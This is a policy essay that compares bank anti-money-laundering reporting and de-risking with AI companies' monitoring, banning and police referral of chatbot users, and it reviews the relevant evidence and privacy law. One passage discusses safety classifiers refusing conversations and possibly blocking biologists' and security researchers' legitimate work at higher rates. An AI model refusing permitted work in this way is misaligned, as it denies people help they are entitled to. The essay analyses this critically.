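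*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, a study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, comes closer to a natural experiment. After Colombia tightened its rules on drug money in the late 2000s, bank deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests that the rules kept some criminal money out of the banks. The banks that lost these deposits then lent less in other parts of the country, and small firms that depended on them invested less and shrank.

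This is better evidence than the cross-country comparison because it follows changes over time in places that the policy affected differently. It indicates that criminals respond to monitoring and that monitoring can also hurt innocent firms. It doesn't show that traffickers sold fewer drugs, since they may have kept their money in cash or bought property instead.

In the enforcement studies discussed earlier, Gara and colleagues measured reports and Takáts counted prosecutions, so these studies also didn't measure crime directly. The number of reports or prosecutions can rise or fall for reasons other than the amount of crime.

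### What a credible evaluation would need

The cheapest improvement would be to follow a random sample of reports. An evaluator could trace 1,000 SARs for five years and record who read each one, whether it led to an investigation, and how the case ended. If 4% of all reports led to something, the estimate from a sample of this size would normally fall between about 3% and 5%. The evaluator would have to include people whom the police investigated and cleared, and ask investigators what they would have known without the report.

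A second test could measure whether the banks' review of alerts adds anything. Investigators could rate a mixture of real SARs and write-ups of alerts that banks had dismissed, without knowing which was which. If they rated both groups about equally, the banks' staff would be adding little by choosing between them. If they rated the SARs much higher, the ratings of the dismissed alerts would give some idea of how much the banks miss. The Law Commission proposed having investigators assess a sample of reports, which would be a step towards this test, although its own samples contained only reports that someone had decided to file.

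To learn whether reporting reduces crime, evaluators would also need a comparison group. The government could introduce a change, such as a higher threshold, in randomly chosen regions or banks first and elsewhere a year or two later. Evaluators would then compare the two groups on an outcome that doesn't depend on bank reports, such as fraud losses in a survey of victims or the fees launderers charge undercover officers. They would have to check whether criminals had moved to banks under the looser rules. They would also need to weigh any reduction in crime against staff time, frozen payments, closed accounts and investigations of innocent people.

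AI companies could run the first two tests fairly easily, at least if the police cooperated. They already have records of the cases they referred and the flags they dismissed. The third test would work for common offenses such as fraud but not for rare ones. Suppose chatbot users commit ten serious attacks in one year and five in the next, after the companies start reporting more people to the police. A drop that large would happen by chance fairly often even if the reporting had no effect. An evaluator might need many years of data to detect even a halving of attacks, and by then the chatbots and how people use them would have changed.

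## Research on account closures and excluded groups

A bank can avoid the work and risk of monitoring customers by refusing to serve them. Regulators call it de-risking when banks close or refuse accounts for a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. This has affected money transfer firms, asylum seekers, and charities that work in war zones. There is good evidence that banks do this, but much weaker evidence on how many innocent people lose access as a result.

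### Why a bank drops a whole class of customers

A bank that wants to make money keeps a customer only if

profit before compliance costs > cost of checks + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

The table applies this to three invented customers. It assumes that regulators fine the bank $50 million if they find laundering it missed.

| | Local shop | Small money transfer firm | Large money transfer firm |
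|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit before compliance costs | $400 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Yearly cost of checks | $50 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of a penalty in a year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected penalty | $50 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| What the bank earns | $300 | −$4,000 | $30,000 |

The bank drops the small transfer firm, even though the firm has a 99.99% chance of causing no penalty in a given year. It keeps the large one, which is twice as likely to get it fined. Banks drop small customers in a risky trade first because those customers bring in less money but can expose the bank to the same fine.

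The bank could try to find the safe firms within the class. Suppose there are 1,000 small transfer firms, of which 100 each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a penalty and 900 have no chance. The average is still 1 in 10,000. The safe firms would earn the bank $1,000 each after ordinary checks, or $900,000 a year in total. Even if a deeper yearly review separated the two kinds perfectly, it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $900 per firm. If it cost $2,000 per firm, the bank would do better to close all 1,000 accounts, including the 900 that pose no risk.

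The bank would keep the small transfer firm if the fine were smaller. With a $5 million fine, the expected penalty falls to $500, and the bank earns $500 a year from the account. Under the original fine, the bank could still profit by raising its fees by more than $4,000, if the firm could afford them. Diamond dealers told the European Banking Authority (2022), an EU agency, that banks rarely reconsidered a closure and asked for much higher fees when they did.

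### What money transfer firms and charities reported

Migrants mostly send money home through transfer firms, which need bank accounts to move it across borders. The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) surveyed governments, banks and transfer firms in the G20 countries. Of the 82 transfer firms that answered, 28% lacked full access to a bank account and 46% had received notice that a bank was about to close one of their accounts. The share of firms with no closed accounts fell from 67% in 2010 to 42% in 2014.

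Most of the 23 firms without full access stayed in business. They sent money through other transfer firms, used personal bank accounts, or transported cash. Six could not operate regularly through banks.

The survey is better evidence that closures were happening than of how common they were. Only 16% of the invited firms replied. Firms that had lost an account had more reason to reply than others, but firms that had already gone out of business couldn't. The evidence from banks is much weaker, since only 25 of the 3,000 banks contacted took part.

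Banks and transfer firms both cited low profits, fear of regulators and damage to the bank's reputation as reasons for account closures, but neither group put actual violations by transfer firms among its top five reasons. Most of the firms (78%) had no record of sanctions. This suggests that banks were reacting more to the industry's reputation than to what particular customers had done. However, a clean record proves little if nobody is checking, and only 13 of the 25 banks thought that governments supervised transfer firms well enough, compared with 11 of the 13 governments.

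Banks also drop other banks. A bank in a small country usually can't process dollar payments itself, so it holds an account with a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, commissioned a World Bank survey on these relationships. According to the board's *Report to the G20 on actions taken* (2015), correspondent services had declined in almost half of the emerging and developing economies surveyed. Over 69% of the banking authorities that responded said remittance companies suffered most, while 44% named smaller domestic banks and 26% named smaller exporters. These percentages reflect officials' impressions rather than counts of closed accounts.

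The two surveys' findings are connected, because some banks closed money transfer firms' accounts for fear of losing their own correspondent banks. A firm can therefore lose its account because a bank in another country dislikes its industry, even if neither bank has found anything wrong with the firm.

The best survey of charities' access to banking is *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) by the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on charities' behalf. It is based on interviews with a random sample of 305 American nonprofits that work abroad. Two-thirds reported trouble with banks, mostly slow transfers, higher fees and extra paperwork. Banks had refused to open an account for about 10% and had closed an account for about 6%. Refusals and closures were therefore much less common than other problems, but a transfer delayed by months can also ruin an aid project.

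#### Muslim charities and Somali remittances

Several well-known closures involved Muslim organizations. In 2014, HSBC told London's Finsbury Park Mosque that it would close the mosque's account because it no longer fitted the bank's appetite for risk. In a 2022 poll by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims, 27% of Muslims reported difficulties with banks, compared with 12% of the general public.

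It is hard to tell how much of this is due to religion itself. Muslim charities often work in countries such as Syria, where sanctions and armed groups would make a bank wary of any charity. Nonprofits told the European Banking Authority that banks had refused them accounts or delayed their transfers because they worked in or near such places. A fair test would compare Muslim and non-Muslim charities of similar size working in the same countries. But a charity that can't get money to Syria faces the same problem whether its bank objected to its religion or to where the money was going. Some nonprofits told the agency they had resorted to carrying cash into conflict areas.

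Somalia depends heavily on money from relatives abroad and has had few banks to receive the money. In 2013, Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest Somali transfer firm, which won a temporary court order keeping the account open. RegReport's *GAO recaps ‘de-risking’ findings in hearing, again suggests review of BSA/AML rules* (2018) describes GAO's testimony to Congress that transfer firms serving Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal had lost accounts. One reason was the extra monitoring banks must do for these customers.

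The firms' accounts do not show how much less money reached Somali families, because some of it took other routes. GAO (2018) warned that money sent outside banks is generally harder to trace and more open to laundering. By excluding these firms, banks reduce their own risk of fines but may make crime harder for the authorities to detect.

### What official reviews found

GAO had more success than the World Bank in getting banks to answer. It surveyed 406 American banks, including the 115 that operated near the Mexican border, about the years 2014 to 2016. The weighted response rate was 46.5%.

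An estimated 80% of the border banks (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts for reasons related to money laundering, but this figure includes any bank that had closed at least one. Two very large banks accounted for most of the closures that respondents reported for 2016, and these closures made up less than 0.5% of their accounts.

Banks also closed many accounts because of something the customer had done. Among border banks that closed accounts for these reasons, 93% cited SARs on the account and 80% cited customers who failed to answer questions properly. GAO does not count a closure as de-risking if the bank had credible evidence of suspicious or illegal activity. The European Banking Authority's broader definition includes decisions about individual customers, so the two agencies' findings are not directly comparable.

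In GAO's survey, 80% of border banks had limited or refused accounts for some types of business because those types attracted more attention from regulators, which is the survey's clearest sign of de-risking. Three-quarters limited or refused accounts for money services businesses, which include transfer firms. One bank dropped used-clothing wholesalers because many people crossed the border to buy from them in cash, and the bank couldn't establish where the cash came from. Another stayed out of a border town because it feared that a penalty over problems there could shut down the whole bank.

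GAO's findings also show how defensive reporting could lead banks to close innocent customers' accounts. Three of the 19 border banks GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of SARs, ranging from one to four. Some bankers admitted to filing SARs only to avoid criticism from examiners. At a bank that did both, a SAR that nobody believed was warranted could be enough to close an account. An AI company that banned users after a fixed number of flags would similarly ban some people because of false alarms, and its heaviest users would be most at risk.

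Closures can be serious even when they are rare. The owner of a produce business in one border community told GAO that it took her almost seven months to open a new account, with help from bankers in several cities on both sides of the border. Her old bank had objected to the volume of money coming from her affiliated Mexican business and would not negotiate.

#### Europe and Britain

The European Banking Authority invited anyone affected by de-risking to write in, and 293 people and organizations did. Only 11 were financial institutions or consumer organizations, and a large share were diamond traders. The agency did not treat the respondents as a representative sample. The vast majority of the national regulators it asked had seen de-risking in their countries, but the agency concluded that its scale "cannot be quantified".

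The banks that responded denied dropping entire categories of customers. The agency compared their answers with those of regulators and customers and decided that the denials were not always true. *Asylum seekers shut out of financial system by some EU banks* (Jones, 2022) described the exclusions as "mishandled efforts" to comply with the rules. Asylum seekers often lack the usual identity documents. The agency had advised banks in 2016 on how to accept them anyway, but this was evidently not enough.

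EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic bank account, but only if the bank can still meet its anti-money-laundering duties. A bank that closes such an account must explain why, which may conflict with the ban on warning customers that they are under suspicion. EU law also requires banks to notify regulators when they refuse an account to a payment company. Some companies reported refusals that were missing from these notifications, so the official records are incomplete.

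In Britain, the private bank Coutts dropped the politician Nigel Farage in 2023. The FCA, the country's financial regulator, then collected data from 34 banks, building societies and payment firms for the year to June 2023. The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report* gives figures for firms in the middle of the range:

| | Applications declined | Accounts terminated |
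|---|---|---|
| Personal | up to 6.7% | up to 3.4% |
| Business | up to 11.4% | up to 6.9% |

These are upper limits on the amount of de-risking at those firms, and the true amount is probably much lower. The most common reasons for refusals, suspensions and closures were dormancy and concerns about financial crime. Closing a dormant account excludes nobody, and some of the concerns about crime must have been justified. JD Supra's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* says that a follow-up review in 2024 found that data on access to accounts were still limited or unclear.

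### Lost branches, correspondents and trade

Statistical studies avoid the problem of who chooses to answer a survey, but they rarely show why a bank left. GAO modeled which US counties would lose a bank branch in the following year. A county with 200 SARs per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose one than a county with no SARs. Counties the government had designated as drug trafficking centers were about 11 points more likely to lose one. These differences remained after GAO accounted for age, income and how urban the county was, all of which predict how many people use mobile banking.

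Many SARs could reflect high compliance costs, a lot of crime, or both, and GAO warned that its model could not separate the two. Of ten border banks that had closed branches, six told GAO that compliance problems played no part, and four said that compliance costs could be a factor. Branch losses along the border were concentrated in a few communities. Calexico, California, lost five of its six branches between 2013 and 2016, while most border counties lost none.

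*On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) uses BIS data on payment messages between banks. The number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. This is roughly what the calculation above predicts, but payment messages do not record why banks withdrew, and banks also cut links to save money or after mergers.

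In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues studied how the loss of correspondent banks affected trade in emerging economies in Europe and Central Asia. When local banks lost their correspondents, the firms that relied on those local banks exported less. The firms made up some of the loss by selling more at home, but their total sales and employment still fell. This is some of the best evidence that de-risking harms people whom no bank suspected of anything. An exporter can lose business because a foreign correspondent bank has decided that dealing with the exporter's whole country is too much trouble.

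### Is the cause regulation, low profit or politics?

The US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking in April 2023, as Congress had required. U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) names profitability as the primary factor in banks' decisions. According to the strategy, the three hardest-hit groups are small and medium-sized money services businesses, nonprofits in high-risk countries, and foreign banks with few transactions. Two of the three are defined partly by being small, as one would expect if profitability drives the decisions.

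Lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a firm that advises banks, objected strongly to the Treasury's explanation, which blamed profits. *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023), a post on the firm's blog, Money Laundering News, calls the explanation "arguably circular". The lawyers argue that risky customers are unprofitable because regulators make them expensive to check and punish banks with the benefit of hindsight. By blaming profits, the Treasury could avoid admitting its own part in the problem.

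Much of this dispute is about words. The strategy's idea of profitability includes the cost of following anti-money-laundering rules, as Davis Polk, another law firm, explains. The formula subtracts both that cost and the expected penalty from profit, so "the account was unprofitable" and "the rules made the bank close it" can describe the same decision. It is more useful to ask whether the bank would keep the customer without the checks and penalties. The small transfer firm in the example would then earn the bank $5,000 a year, so the rules are responsible for its exclusion. The bank would still close an account that loses money before any checks.

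No study has run this test on real accounts. The GAO survey supports Ballard Spahr's view, since most border banks said attention from regulators affected which customers they would serve. Bankers have an interest in blaming regulators, but the Treasury's own interviews also support this view. Banks told the Treasury that they did not know what regulators expected, that examiners were inconsistent, and that they therefore avoided some types of customer to be safe. Low profit probably matters most in correspondent banking, where some relationships between banks bring in very little business.

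#### Closures over political views

Politicians on the right in both Britain and the United States have argued that banks use compliance as a pretext for dropping customers they disagree with. British law already forbids banks from denying someone a personal account because of lawful political views, as the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* explains. The FCA's first review found no firm that had closed an account "primarily because of a customer's political views", but the data came from the firms and the regulator had not yet verified it. The 2024 follow-up found no evidence that firms had used political beliefs as a rationale.

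A bank can consider a customer's politics without closing the account "primarily" because of them. Internal documents from Coutts discussed Farage's opinions as well as the account's finances. The FCA also found that firms used "reputational risk" in different ways to justify closures. In GAO's survey of American banks, about 68% of border banks that had closed accounts cited the reputational risk of a type of customer. The term is so vague that it could apply to gambling companies, unpopular politicians or almost anyone else.

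In August 2025, President Trump's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* told regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance and to look for banks that had dropped customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. Two regulators proposed a rule to this effect in October. In December, one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks all had policies between 2020 and 2023 that restricted some lawful industries, including oil, firearms, tobacco and cryptocurrency, or required extra approval for them.

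These findings support the claim that banks treated some industries differently for reasons other than crime. They are much weaker evidence that banks closed people's accounts because of how they voted, since a policy on lending to coal companies doesn't affect a coal miner's checking account. Reuters searched more than 8,000 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator about closed accounts and found only a few dozen containing words such as "politics" or "conservative".

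That count is not conclusive either, because customers often do not know why a bank dropped them. SARs are secret, so a customer who loses an account over suspicious transfers may reasonably suspect a political motive. The same secrecy would make it easy for a bank with political motives to hide them.

### Whom AI companies exclude

AI companies exclude some groups openly. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services only in listed countries, which do not include China. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies that are more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore can therefore lose access without anyone accusing it of misuse. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's could force companies under their control to share data or help intelligence agencies.

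This is a documented case of excluding a whole class of customers, but the motive differs from that of a bank that drops customers too small to be worth checking. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The rule is also public, whereas an applicant rejected by a bank may never learn that the bank refuses the whole industry. Its weakness is similar to that of bank exclusions, though, because people who lose access can use resellers or switch to Chinese models that Anthropic cannot monitor.

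AI companies have less reason than banks to drop users over the cost of checking them, because software does most of the checking and the companies are rarely fined for missing an offender. New penalties could change that. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a company must pay $10 million for every attacker it misses. If it misses them all, the expected penalty is $10 per user. That is a small expense for a company that earns $240 a year from each subscriber, but a company that earns $5 from each free user would lose money on them. It might respond by ending free access in countries where few people pay. This is conjecture, but it applies a calculation that banks already make.

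#### Biologists and security researchers

Another group at risk is people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as biologists who ask about viruses and security researchers who ask how to break into computers. AI companies have started to offer verified researchers looser restrictions, which implies that the normal restrictions interfere with legitimate work.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Anthropic's improved classifiers refused one in 2,000 conversations in real traffic. If biologists accounted for 1% of conversations but half of the refusals, the classifiers would block one in 40 of their conversations and about one in 4,000 of everyone else's. This example is invented, and the real distribution could be better or worse. To find out, a company would need to measure refusals separately for people who work in fields such as biology, including how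 often a refusal stopped the work and how often the user just rephrased the question.

#### Language and dialect

Researchers have measured unequal errors between groups of speakers, mostly in systems that do not look for the kinds of misuse that lead to a ban or police referral. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements by imaginary defendants. The models convicted 69% of those who spoke African American English and 62% of those who spoke standard American English, although the statements had nothing to do with any crime. The setting is artificial, but an AI company that uses language models to review flagged users should worry that dialect could affect those reviews too.

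Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, tested seven tools for detecting AI-written text. On average, the tools wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by people learning English, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. The tools treated simple, predictable wording, which learners use more, as a sign of AI. Sap and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the training data, so adding more labels of the same kind would not have removed it.

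A gap like this matters more when offenders are rare. When one user in 1,000 is an offender, half of the people flagged by the earlier chatbot detector are offenders. If its false positive rate were 0.3% instead of 0.1% for speakers of one dialect, only a quarter of the flagged speakers of that dialect would be offenders. A reviewer who didn't know about the difference would trust flags on those speakers as much as flags on other users.

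Nobody has shown that AI companies' misuse detectors have a gap of this size, or that innocent speakers of any dialect lose their accounts more often than other innocent users. The large AI companies do not appear to publish how many users they wrongly ban by language, country or profession. Likewise, no country seems to publish figures, by nationality or religion, on customers whose accounts banks closed over suspected money laundering, or on how many of those customers turned out to be innocent.

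An AI company could fill part of this gap without asking users who they are. It could have people rewrite several thousand harmless conversations in different languages and dialects, keeping the meaning the same, and compare how often its detectors flag each version. Banks have no equivalent test because they can't change a remittance's destination from Somalia to Switzerland and keep everything else the same.

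## Court rulings, leaks and other evidence on privacy

American banks can report their customers to the government without a warrant because the Supreme Court decided in the 1970s that people have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records. Courts will probably give chatbot conversations more protection, but that protection would restrict the government and would not stop a company from reading its users' chats.

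### How bank records lost their protection

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Opponents of the Bank Secrecy Act argued in court that a bank forced to keep records on its customers was acting as the government's agent and therefore seizing those records. According to Justia's summary of the case, a lower court upheld the rules on keeping records and reporting foreign transactions but blocked the rules on reporting domestic ones. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld all three sets of rules, according to LAW.co's *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz, Secretary of the Treasury, et al*.

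In *Shultz*, the Court did not decide whether the government may make a bank report someone on suspicion. The domestic reports in the case were the automatic ones on large cash transactions, and the suspicious activity report (SAR) dates from the 1990s. Two of the justices in the majority warned that a much wider reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

The broader ruling came two years later in *United States v. Miller*. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had subpoenaed a man's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. This is known as the third-party doctrine, and in 1979 the Court extended it to the phone numbers people dial. According to the summary of *Miller*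 reproduced by Tax Notes, the Bank Secrecy Act's recordkeeping rules did not change the result. The government can therefore order a bank to record what its customers do and then treat the customers as having volunteered the information.

Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants someone's bank records generally needs the customer's consent, a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request. It must also normally notify the customer, who can object in court. However, the Act does not cover information that another federal law requires banks to report, so these protections do not apply when a bank reports a customer under such a law.

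### Why chats may get more protection

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that investigators need a warrant to obtain the contents of someone's emails from the provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of location records held by phone companies. The Court reasoned that the records revealed far more than deposit slips do, and that people can hardly avoid creating them because modern life requires a phone.

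The most recent ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union obtained a warrant for Google's records of which phones had been nearby. Google recorded phones' locations about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The government had argued that two hours of data revealed little and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on location tracking. The majority rejected both arguments and noted that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something.

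The majority also compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. Saved chats fit this description well because users can reread, search and delete them.

A prosecutor could still argue that a chat is more like a deposit slip than an email, because the user is addressing the company's own system rather than using it to send a message to someone else. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches, as the lawyer Fallon points out, and many questions to chatbots are much like searches. *Chatrie* left *Miller* in place, although Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that the Court had never persuasively justified the third-party doctrine. On balance, courts seem likely to require a warrant for the contents of chats,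 but the Supreme Court has not considered the question.

### A duty to report and a duty to search

The company that runs a chatbot doesn't need a warrant, even if police do. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man convicted of attempted child sexual exploitation argued that Yahoo and Facebook had acted as government agents when they searched his accounts. The court ruled against him because the law required the companies to report child sexual abuse material but not to look for it. "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", it wrote, in a line quoted by de Mello Barreto. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors that Make an Electronic Service Provider*, one of the three judges dissented on one of the searches because she thought the company's user agreement had made it a government agent.

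Banks are not free in this way, since regulators can punish them for monitoring too little. Their monitoring is lawful mainly because of *Miller*, which held that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records. A law requiring AI companies to monitor chats as banks monitor accounts might have neither defense, because the companies would be searching on the government's orders and courts may well consider the chats private. American law therefore leaves more room for a weak duty to report than for a full copy of the bank monitoring system.

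The law is less settled on what police may do with a company's report. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* explains that police may repeat a search a private party has already made, but need a warrant to go further. Courts disagree about how this applies to reports of child abuse images. In a 2021 case, the Ninth Circuit required a warrant because software had matched the images to known ones but no Google employee had opened them. If courts took the same approach to chats, police might need a warrant to read a conversation that only a classifier had flagged, but not one that a human reviewer had already read. Human review protects innocent users from false alarms, but if a reviewer wrongly suspects a user, it could also allow police to read that user's conversation without a warrant.

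### De Mello Barreto's proposal and its weak points

De Mello Barreto wrote in March 2025, more than a year before *Chatrie*, and suggested safeguards for a monitoring law in case courts gave chats more protection than bank records:

- Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure.
- Companies could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk.
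- Companies would delete the data they collected after a fixed period, unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of another crime.
- Independent boards would check that monitoring did not spread, and users could sue over improper access.

*Chatrie* makes such safeguards more likely to be necessary. De Mello Barreto thought the case for protecting chats was weaker because users type them deliberately, whereas a phone records its location automatically. The Supreme Court has now rejected a similar argument about a feature that users had to turn on.

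De Mello Barreto concedes that a duty to report may discourage companies from looking for misuse. Companies could also make looking impossible by running models on users' devices or by using encryption that lets a model process text the company can't read. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI searches for child abuse material without being required to. But OpenAI is a large company with a reputation to protect, and a small company might prefer not to know about misuse.

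Requiring companies to look would abandon the distinction on which *Rosenow* depends. Lawmakers could instead reward monitoring, for example by protecting companies that do it from lawsuits. This might work, but a very generous reward could create the same problem, because courts can also treat a private search as the government's own if officials encouraged it enough.

Restricting the scan to catastrophic threats protects privacy, but it makes false alarms harder to avoid because these offenders are the rarest. A fixed list of signs would also miss methods nobody had foreseen. Deleting data protects privacy too, but user-level monitoring needs an account's history, and a company that has deleted its dismissed flags cannot go back to check how many it should have taken seriously.

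The limit on reuse would probably be the hardest to maintain. Congress wrote the Bank Secrecy Act to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and in 2001 it added intelligence work against terrorism. American investigators now use bank reports most often to investigate fraud. If police found evidence of a murder in a chat flagged for a question about pathogens, legislators would face strong pressure to make an exception.

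### The European position

European Union law already applies two of these safeguards to banks. Under the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, banks must generally delete a customer's data five years after the relationship ends, though countries can allow up to five more years. Banks also may not use data from anti-money-laundering checks for unrelated purposes such as marketing.

The EU is more restrictive about scanning private messages. Messaging services need an exemption from its privacy rules to search for child sexual abuse material. According to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*, the previous exemption expired on April 3, 2026, after Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, failed to agree on an extension. For more than three months, services had no specific legal basis for scanning. The governments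 approved a new exemption on July 23, as the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records. It runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The EU is still negotiating permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions in late November, based on a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine governments wanted to let services search for known and new abuse images, and for adults grooming children. Parliament wanted searches only of specific users, only for known images, and only with approval in advance. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that a judge would have to give that approval. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning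 mandate*, publicized an open letter against the plans from nearly 600 scientists. The next round of talks was due on December 8.

These rules concern messages between people, so they presumably do not cover conversations with a chatbot. But if lawmakers extended Parliament's approach to chatbots, it would rule out most of the monitoring AI companies now do, because the companies scan everyone's chats to find out whom to suspect. It would also limit scanning to exact matches, which produce the fewest false alarms.

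### What happened to the data banks collected

The best-known leak of SARs came from inside the government. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and more than 100 other news organizations published the FinCEN Files, which drew on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. A judge later sentenced a former senior adviser at FinCEN to six months in prison for giving SARs to a BuzzFeed reporter.

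The journalists used the reports to show that large banks had kept moving money for customers they found suspicious. In *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files*, Taggart relays experts' view that this is a loophole, because banks that report a transaction can still profit from it and are "all but immunized from prosecution". The claim about immunity seems too strong, since the legal protection covers reporting, not laundering. The leak served the public interest, but it also showed the risk to innocent customers. A SAR contains names, account details and a suspicion that no court has tested, and the person it describes cannot reply to a report they have never seen.

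According to Taggart, GAO found that only 4% to 8% of state and local police departments asked for a search of the database in 2018. But the FBI's software checks every SAR, so it has probably searched, without a warrant, the details of most customers who appear in one, even if no local detective looked them up.

Banks also share customer information informally. In March 2024, the Republican staff of a House subcommittee reported that Bank of America had given the FBI a list of customers who had used its cards in the Washington area around January 6, 2021, when a crowd attacked the Capitol. The FBI had no subpoena or warrant. The staff also found that FinCEN had circulated material to banks that suggested searching payment messages for terms such as "TRUMP" and "MAGA". The subcommittee had a partisan purpose, but its account of the list rests partly on testimony from FBI officials. Almost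 everyone on such a list would have been in Washington for ordinary reasons. An AI company could face a similar request after an attack, such as one for a list of everyone who had recently asked about the building.

### Do people hold back when someone may be watching?

Some of the better evidence that surveillance deters innocent people comes from Wikipedia. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 terrorism-related articles before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by at least a fifth. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so most of the people who stopped were presumably innocent. But Penney could not follow individual readers, and interest in terrorism may have declined for other reasons.

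No comparable study seems to exist for chatbots. Christakis (2026) states in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves, but the research compares companies' policies and interfaces, not users' behavior. Most of the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) took no steps to protect their privacy, although a few avoided voice conversations for fear of disclosing too much.

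Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found a similar gap between attitudes and behavior. Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Each person also rated 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their chats. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the data and why. Changing the recipient from a hospital to a government agency, or the purpose from advertising to fighting terrorism, did not detectably affect the ratings. People objected less if they had consented, or if the data were anonymous or had personal details removed. A police referral can offer few of these protections, because it is useful only if it identifies the user.

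People may still confide in chatbots partly because they don't know who can see what they write. CyberInsider reported that in a survey by DuckDuckGo, which markets its products on privacy, only 25% of respondents knew that courts or law enforcement could subpoena chatbot records. If people confide for that reason, their openness today is poor evidence of how they will behave once arrests based on chats become widely known.

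Users in distress, whom a company most wants to help, may be the first to stop confiding in a chatbot that monitors them. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to a chatbot was that they did not want to burden other people. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. However, the survey recorded this as a preference, not an observed change in behavior, and escalation can mean much less than calling the police.

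Even a small effect of this kind could matter. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a service with a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. If fear of being reported stopped 5% of them from mentioning it, that would be 75,000 people, more than seven times the 10,000 would-be offenders in the earlier example. An unknown number of them might turn to a friend or a doctor instead.

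### Who can read chats, and who asks for them

Human reviewers at the company can read flagged chats, and some companies also have people read chats for other purposes, such as improving the model. Only Google's Gemini chatbot prominently warns users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article on Christakis's research from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Reviewed chats can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them. One provider may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety classifier scores for up to seven. Banks must keep copies of their suspicious activity reports for five years.

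Governments also request chats directly. A policy from OpenAI (2026) requires American authorities to obtain a warrant or its equivalent for the contents of chats, but a subpoena can be enough for details such as a user's name. The company can make exceptions when someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It promises to notify users before disclosing their data to a government, unless the law forbids this or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency.

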